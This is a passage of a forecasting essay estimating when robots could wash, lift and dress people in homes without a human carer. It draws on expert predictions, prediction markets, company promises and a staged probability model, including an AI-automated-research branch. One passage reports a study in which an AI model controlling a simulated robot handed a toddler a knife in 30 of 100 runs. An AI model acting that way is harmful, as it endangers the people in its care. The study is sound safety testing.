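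In January 2026 Brooks found that a few laboratories had demonstrated machines for single care tasks, but he saw no general solution coming. He added that today's humanoids fail dangerously in prolonged contact with people. The 2028 limit seems likely to hold. The most likely challenge to it would be published evidence from a company such as Zuowei, which already says its humanoids can help with all these tasks.

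Brooks thinks his predictions have been slightly too optimistic. He predicted that the first laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house would come no earlier than 2025. None had appeared by January 2026, and he now doubts that such robots will be in use this decade. The delay doesn't strictly contradict a "no earlier than" prediction, but Brooks counts it against himself when the predicted year arrives without a demonstration.

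Brooks's scepticism has been more accurate about working products than about laboratory demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's robot cleaned peanut butter off its own hand within months of Brooks citing the task as out of reach. M4 falls between the two, since it requires a robot that works for months in 50 homes but doesn't require customers.

His newer prediction, for the ten years to January 2036, is that the dexterity of robots in real use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He also expects walking humanoids to stay unsafe near people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanism. He allows that dexterity may improve markedly, which makes the first prediction hard to score, because people will disagree about what counts as pathetic. Neither prediction rules out M4 by 2036, since a wheeled robot with mediocre hands and an ordinary hoist might be enough.

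In her Hoover Institution interview, Okamura said she expects single-purpose devices to be useful within five to ten years. She expects humanoids to be caring for people at home in 20 to 25 years, or roughly 2045 to 2050 counting from the mid-2020s. The humanoid estimate includes the time for robots to become cheaper than human carers, so it falls somewhere between M4 and M5. Her date for M4 alone would presumably be earlier.

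### Forecasting sites

The closest thing to a public forecast of robotic bodily care is Metaculus' question about a nappy-changing robot. The table gives the median forecasts for this question and for easier ones about household robots.

| Question | Median forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nappy-changing robot on sale | June 2040 | 17 | December 2024 |
| Nappy-changing robot on sale | July 2041 | 18 | November 2025 |
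| Reliable, general household robot developed | August 2032 | 53 | November 2025 |
| Tesla humanoids available to US consumers | May 2029 | 161 | October 2025 |
| General-purpose robot that learns from video, under $20,000, before 2030 | 45% chance | 72 | November 2025 |
| General-purpose robot that learns from video, under $20,000, before 2030 | 74% chance | 112 | July 2026 |
| Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | 3.47 million | 23 | October 2025 |

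All but one of these forecasts predate Sunday's and Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes, so some have probably changed since. The newest, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, rose by 29 percentage points in about eight months. One reason its forecasters gave is that many robots already cost less than $20,000. A cheap robot that learns new chores could still be useless for washing anyone, so this rise should hardly affect M4.

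The nappy forecast is very uncertain. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of the probability before May 2033 and another quarter after December 2060. Only 18 people had taken part, so a few new forecasters could move the median by years. The task also differs from changing an adult's pad, because a baby is light enough for today's robots to lift but wriggles and can't follow instructions.

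Metaculus forecasters expected a nappy-changing robot about nine years after a general household robot. This gap is more useful than either date. Part of it arises because the nappy-changing robot must be on sale, while the household robot only has to be developed. The rest is a rough estimate of how much harder it is to handle a body than household objects.

#### Disagreement over the same robot

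In December 2025, traders in Manifold's market on a very similar household robot, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, gave it a 49% chance before 2030, down from 67% in January. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance before late April 2029, with a median date in August 2032. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives about a 30% chance by the start of 2030.

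Some of the difference may come from the criteria. The Manifold question requires a robot to complete five kinds of chore, and traders disagreed over whether the robot must be on sale. One argued that it need only have satisfied users outside the company that developed it. Another thought polished company videos showed little about reliability in real homes. The market price also swings for unclear reasons, and one trader asked why it had risen from 40% to 60% since August.

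Manifold's question about a robot carer by 2040 is even less informative, because its creator set trading to close in February 2024 by mistake.

#### How many robots

The forecast of 3.47 million in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) is probably too high, judging by production estimates. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that continued, they would build about 22 million by the end of 2030, and about a sixth of them would have to go into homes to meet the forecast. But Epoch warns that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny base. Four-legged robots, whose output doubles every ten months, are a more reliable guide. At that rate, manufacturers would build only about 1.8 million humanoids by then, and many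 would go to warehouses and laboratories.

The clearest result came from a Manifold market, *1X NEO humanoid robot ships to first consumer homes*, which in April 2026 gave a 9% chance that a NEO would reach a customer's home by 30 June. None did; in July 1X was still promising the first deliveries by the end of the year. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, so 0 is perfect and a constant 50% forecast earns 0.25. The market scored 0.09² ≈ 0.008, which is excellent, but it had only five traders and one result proves very little.

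Another market's price was misleading because its rule was loosely worded. In June 2026, Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?* showed a 17% chance that Optimus "or another humanoid robot" would be on sale to the public before 2027. Chinese humanoids were already on sale, so the literal answer was yes. Traders were evidently betting on Tesla alone.

### What companies promised

When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it promised the first deliveries in 2026. The company said it sold its first year's output within five days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* later gave the target as the end of the year. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report of a paying customer having a NEO at home. With under four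 weeks left, 1X could still keep its promise with a handful of deliveries.

The harder promise is that the robot will do the work itself. The Robot Report wrote that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off lights from its first day. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, February 2026) noted that it still needed help. In October the Russian magazine Computerra described it as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

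Tesla's dates have slipped more often. In September 2022 Fortune reported that Elon Musk planned to put an Optimus robot in every home, and Musk said that week that Tesla could take orders within three to five years. In October 2026 he moved customer deliveries to late 2027, at the end of that range, and blamed the hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla has started making its first production-quality units. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) contrasts the company's target of 20,000 robots a week with its trouble with the hands. That weekly target is more than Epoch's estimate for the whole world in 2025.

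Other industry claims have done no better. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said humanoids would match human-level ability that year, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In September, Figure's robots failed 44% of their attempts at three simple chores. Brooks quotes an unnamed chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Even if output kept doubling every six months, factories worldwide would have built only about 5.5 million by the end of 2029, too few even if all of them went to American homes.

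Newer companies have become more careful. Tuesday Labs, a New York start-up, is taking $200 deposits on a two-legged home robot called Voxel, with deliveries in 2028 or later, according to *Media Monitor*. Even that timeline may be optimistic, because Voxel still needs a major hardware redesign. Its listed chores include watering plants and fetching things, but no bodily care.

Public research projects miss dates too, as Sugano's team did with its 2025 goal of lifting people into wheelchairs.

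### Why the forecasts differ

Most of the disagreement among the forecasts disappears once they are sorted by what the robot has to do, because the later dates are for harder jobs. A company can sell a humanoid that depends on operators in 2026. The forecasting sites give dates of around 2030 to 2032 for a robot that does ordinary chores reliably, and around 2041 for one that can change a baby. Okamura expects general care robots in homes around 2045 to 2050. Using the date for the first robot to predict the last would give an answer about 20 years too early.

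Who was asked matters less, but it pushes the forecasts towards earlier dates. The Delphi panel, LEAP and Metaculus draw mainly on people who follow AI and have watched software improve very quickly. Few of them are likely to have washed or lifted a frail adult for a living. None of the forecasts above came from a panel of carers or occupational therapists, who would know better which parts of the work go wrong. Carers might underestimate the technology, so a good survey would include both groups and report their forecasts separately.

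Companies give the earliest dates because early dates attract deposits, investors and engineers, and missing them has done Tesla and 1X little harm so far. Sceptics have incentives too. Brooks has a reputation as a sceptic to maintain, and his company makes wheeled robots. But he publishes his mistakes every year, which few of the optimists do. Delphi panellists risked nothing by being wrong. Metaculus forecasters earn points, but they have little reason to keep updating their forecasts on a question that may not resolve until 2041.

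A forecaster can therefore treat a company's date as the earliest plausible one for the product the company describes, and should check whether that product depends on a human operator. Crowd forecasts deserve more weight, but the only one about handling a person's body came from 18 people and was a year old by late 2026.

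## Combining the evidence into a dated forecast

M4, care without a human carer in unfamiliar homes, has an even chance of happening by 2043, a 10% chance of happening by 2033, and a 10% chance of happening after 2087 or never. These dates are an original estimate and rest heavily on judgement. The calculation is simple, so a reader who disagrees with a duration can change it and see how far the dates move.

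### Where robots stand today

Robots have reached M3 in feeding for some people, but in toileting they can do little more than roll someone onto one side. Bodily care as a whole reaches a milestone only when the slowest task does, so it has not yet reached M1.

According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but little of a nurse's work even in highly controlled settings.

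### How long each stage may take

The table splits the remaining time into four stages. Each has a one-in-ten chance of taking less than the low figure, an even chance of taking less than the middle one, and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than the high one. The figures assume that people will keep doing most of the research.

| Stage | Low (years) | Middle (years) | High (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
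| From today to a whole morning's care on a healthy volunteer | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| From there to a trial with people who need care (M2) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| From M2 to a supervised trial in homes (M3) | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| From M3 to care without a human carer (M4) | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Simple sum | 7 | 18 | 47 |

A well-funded laboratory could demonstrate a morning's care on a volunteer within three years if it combined an ordinary hoist, a washing toilet seat and a feeding arm with a robot that can roll and dress people. Seven years is more realistic because nobody seems to have shown a robot fitting a sling or changing a pad on a person, and few laboratories are trying. Sixteen years would fit Brooks's view that new ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid demonstrations, and it becomes likely if robots need durable touch sensors over their whole bodies.

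**M2.** A laboratory that already has a care-home partner and ethics approval could start within a year. Two years leaves time to deal with weak, stiff or frightened people. Five years is plausible if an early patient gets hurt.

**M3.** One year would be enough if the machine already fits in an ordinary bathroom. Three years would allow time to make it smaller, arrange insurance and have a carer on standby in each home. A complete redesign could take eight years.

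**M4.** The two-year estimate covers a period of supervised care, the 90-day trial and the audit. Waymo took four years to go from giving one blind passenger a ride to serving its first invited customers, and the six-year estimate adds time for contact with frail bodies. The eighteen-year estimate is based on surgery, where a human has always been present.

The middle figures for the last three stages add up to 11 years, close to the 12-year middle estimate from the historical cases.

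### Why the extremes do not simply add

The low figures add up to seven years, but the chance of M4 arriving that quickly is well below 10%. If the stages were unrelated, the chance of all four taking less time than their low figures would be 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴). Fast stages would usually offset slow ones, so a total above 47 years is also unlikely.

The lengths of the stages are partly correlated, though, because better robot models or more money would shorten all of them.

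The calculation treats each duration as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits projects, which can overrun by decades but can't take less than no time. For each stage,

σ = ln(high / low) / 2.56

mean = middle × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread. The first stage has a σ of about 0.65 and a mean of 8.7 years. The four means add up to about 24 years. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the durations, the total is roughly lognormal too.

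| How the stages relate | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 12 years | 21 years | 39 years |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 9 years | 20 years | 44 years |
| Rise and fall together | 7 years | 18 years | 47 years |

The middle total is 20 years rather than 18 because a slow stage can lose more time than a fast stage can save.

The forecast should also allow for M4 never happening, because adapted homes and remotely steered robots might serve people well enough that nobody pays for the strict version. Giving this a 10% chance moves the 10% year to 2036 and the 50% year to 2048, and leaves no 90% year.

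One piece of evidence suggests that these dates are too early. Anthropic estimates that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, there is an even chance that robots will be able to do a typical task they can't do today within about 34 years (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5). In the table, the first full demonstration of care comes after only seven years.

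The shorter figure seems justified because robots couldn't learn from large datasets for most of those 50 years, and because robots have already done many parts of the job in laboratories. But a forecaster who trusts long-run averages more should make the dates later by a decade or more.

### If AI automates research

The largest disagreement about M4 is more about AI research than about robots. If AI systems soon do the work of the best human scientists, the stages above might take much less time.

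#### What the two sides expect

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By autumn, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics in which AI has advanced fastest. A researcher can quickly measure whether a new training method works, so an AI can try thousands. He answers the objection that progress in one narrow field needn't spread to others by arguing that learning methods are general. For example, the transformer came from work on translation and later proved good at generating images.

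In a software-only explosion, AI systems improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement speeds up the next. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%.

Erdil, who is on the cautious side of the debate, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. If that includes bodily care, he expects M4 slightly earlier than 2043.

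Larger panels expect a longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

But the panel has underestimated AI progress before. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed, although one reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems.

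#### General AI models already control robots

GPT-6 Astra, the general model that outranked the public robot policies on RoboDojo, completed 22.5% of its attempts in the simulated tests in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026). The best specialised policy completed 19.3%, and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.5, completed 0.9%. Few specialised robot models have improved so much in one generation.

Astra was much worse than the best specialised policy at precision tasks (4% against 17%), and bodily care involves many of them. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that it pauses for seconds to reason and is far too large to run on board a robot. A specialised model can still draw on what a general model has learned. *ScaleVLA* (2026) connects a 552-billion-parameter vision-language model to a smaller network that produces the movements, which improved performance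 on contact-sensitive tasks. Many robot models build on vision-language models of only a few billion parameters, so they could use much larger ones.

AI agents can also run robot experiments. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents controlled up to eight two-armed robots. Humans first helped the agents build a way to automatically reset each task and check the result. The agents then wrote training code, tested it on the robots, studied the failures and tried again. They reached 99% success at jobs such as cutting a zip tie, with up to eight tries allowed for each success.

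That is impressive, but the experiment also shows limits to the speedup. All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues compared learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of them failed with a real block. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time from about five hours to two, a speedup of only about two and a half times, and the agents spent more of their time reading each other's results. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more generally that when AI supplies research labour in bulk, the main limit may become the difficulty of dividing the work and combining the results.

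#### What AI researchers could not hurry

**Physical testing.** A program can reset a zip tie between attempts, but it can't make a tired volunteer ready for another. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* adds that a simulation can suggest a good layout for touch sensors, but only use will show how they hold up after a month. Repairs also take time. In SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, two founders of a robotics start-up describe a laboratory waiting two weeks for a motor. They sell access to shared robots, so they have a reason to emphasize such delays.

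A reader of Inference Magazine objected that superhuman AI could steer existing robots, since people learn to operate one remotely within hours. This argument is good for feeding and dressing but weaker for lifting, because an expert operator who tried to lift a mannequin with AIREC couldn't do it reliably. An AI with faster reactions might lift the mannequin reliably, but the robot would still need stronger motors to lift an adult.

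Manufacturing would hardly delay M4, since a 50-home trial needs perhaps a hundred machines, but it matters for M5. Anthropic finds robots cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks and expects that share to take 40 years to reach 10% if prices follow past trends. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how robots that build robots could break that trend, though some research would still have to wait for physical facilities.

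**Trial data.** AI can't supply the hundreds of years of combined care needed to show that a robot is as safe as a carer.

**Approval.** AI could draft the safety case and the ethics application overnight, but committees would still, reasonably, want to watch the robot with a few people before allowing it to work with more. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that nearly always behaved well in written scenarios. When the models controlled a simulated robot, one of them brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so real rates would differ, but a model that behaves well in text can clearly still act dangerously when it controls a robot.

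#### The two branches

The fork is whether, by the end of 2031, AI can do the computer-based part of robotics research as well as the best human experts. If it can, a reasonable set of durations is:

| Stage | Low (years) | Middle (years) | High (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A whole morning's care on a volunteer | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| M2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| M3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| M4 | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |

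The middle figures fall from 18 years to 9.5. Building hardware, recruiting people and watching for harm take up much of the remaining time, which limits the reduction. The chance of never reaching M4 falls to 5% in this branch.

The forecast gives the automated branch a weight of 40%. Kokotajlo would give it more weight, and the expert panel much less. Erdil's estimate of 10% to 20% is for a more extreme event over a shorter period, so it isn't directly comparable.

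| Branch | Weight | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does not automate research by 2031 | 60% | 2036 | 2048 | None |
| AI automates research by 2031 | 40% | 2032 | 2037 | 2051 |
| Combined | 100% | 2033 | 2043 | 2087 |

The combined forecast gives M4 about a 2% chance of happening by the end of 2030, 20% by the end of 2035 and 70% by the end of 2050. The year when the probability reaches 90% is the least reliable number, because it depends on the 8% chance that M4 never happens. If M4 does happen, there is a 90% chance that it happens by about 2063.

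The median is about 2046 if the weight is cut to 20% and about 2040 if it is raised to 70%, a smaller difference than the strength of the debate might suggest. The durations matter at least as much, so a forecaster with limited time would learn more from studying sling-fitting than from arguing about superintelligence.

### How the date moves with the question

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. The M4 forecast is similarly sensitive. Each row below changes one assumption, shortens the middle durations to match, and shrinks both branches in the same proportion.

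| Change | Middle durations (years) | 50% year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 18 | 2043 |
| Stages overlap | 7 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 15 | 2040 |
| Fitted bathroom allowed | 5 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 12 | 2037 |
| Feeding and dressing only | 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 11 | 2036 |
| Remote staff may steer the robot | 4 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 9 | 2035 |

Overlapping the stages saves three years because a company could begin home trials of dressing while still working on lifting. The main forecast assumes the stages follow one another because ethics committees would probably insist on some order.

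A fitted bathroom gives the robot a level floor, rails and room to turn. It doesn't help with dressing in bed or changing pads at night, so the saving is smaller than it would be if installers could adapt the bedroom too.

A robot that only feeds and dresses people avoids the heaviest lifting and most of the intimate cleaning, but it still has to roll some people over to put their trousers on.

Remote steering saves the most time, although lifting would remain hard to do from a distance.

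### Updating the forecast

New evidence should move the forecast by an amount that depends on how much more likely that evidence is if M4 is coming soon than if it isn't. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if M4 will arrive by the chosen date, divided by the chance of seeing it if M4 won't.

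For example, M4 has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose a robot then does something that is three times as likely if M4 will arrive by that date as if it won't. The odds rise to 0.75, and the chance rises to 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

It is also evidence when a sign doesn't appear. Suppose a sign had a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if M4 was on course for 2035, and a 20% chance otherwise. If it fails to appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and the chance that M4 is on course for 2035 falls from 20% to 11%. People often forget this step because the absence of a sign isn't reported as news.

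The ratios below apply to the chance of M4 by the end of 2035. The two for automated research follow from the branches above, and the rest are rough guesses.

| Sign | Direction | Multiply the odds by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A robot changes a pad on a volunteer, cleaning included, by 2029 | Earlier | 3 |
| A developer reports at least ten hours of bodily care per human intervention in new homes by 2030 | Earlier | 3 |
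| AI matches the best human researchers at computer-based robotics work by 2031 | Earlier | 2.3 |
| A robot fits a sling to a volunteer, or lifts one, without help by 2028 | Earlier | 2 |
| Pretrained robot models clearly beat untrained ones at washing or dressing new people | Earlier | 1.7 |
| Someone releases thousands of hours of touch recordings from real care | Earlier | 1.5 |
| AI-controlled robots fold laundry at human speed in 2027 | Earlier | 1.2 |
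| A company releases a video of a robot washing or dressing someone | Earlier | 1.1 |
| A home humanoid ships with remote operators doing the chores | Neither | 1 |
| Dressing robots still fail in 2030 when the person's arm drops | Later | 0.5 |
| A serious injury leads regulators to halt care-robot trials | Later | 0.5 |
| AI has not matched the best human researchers at that work by 2031 | Later | 0.4 |
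| No robot has lifted an adult, or fitted a sling to one, without help by 2030 | Later | 0.4 |

Robots folding laundry would be weak evidence that bodily care is near, because Erdil already expects them to do it in 2027 and because folding tests little of what handling a body requires. A video is even weaker evidence because, as Newman points out, it may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to suit the robot.

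Multiplying the ratios works only when the signs are independent. Better AI would make several of them more likely at once, so a forecaster who saw both automated research and a successful pad change in 2029 should multiply the odds by perhaps 4 or 5 rather than the full 6.9. Several reports of the same robot count as one sign.
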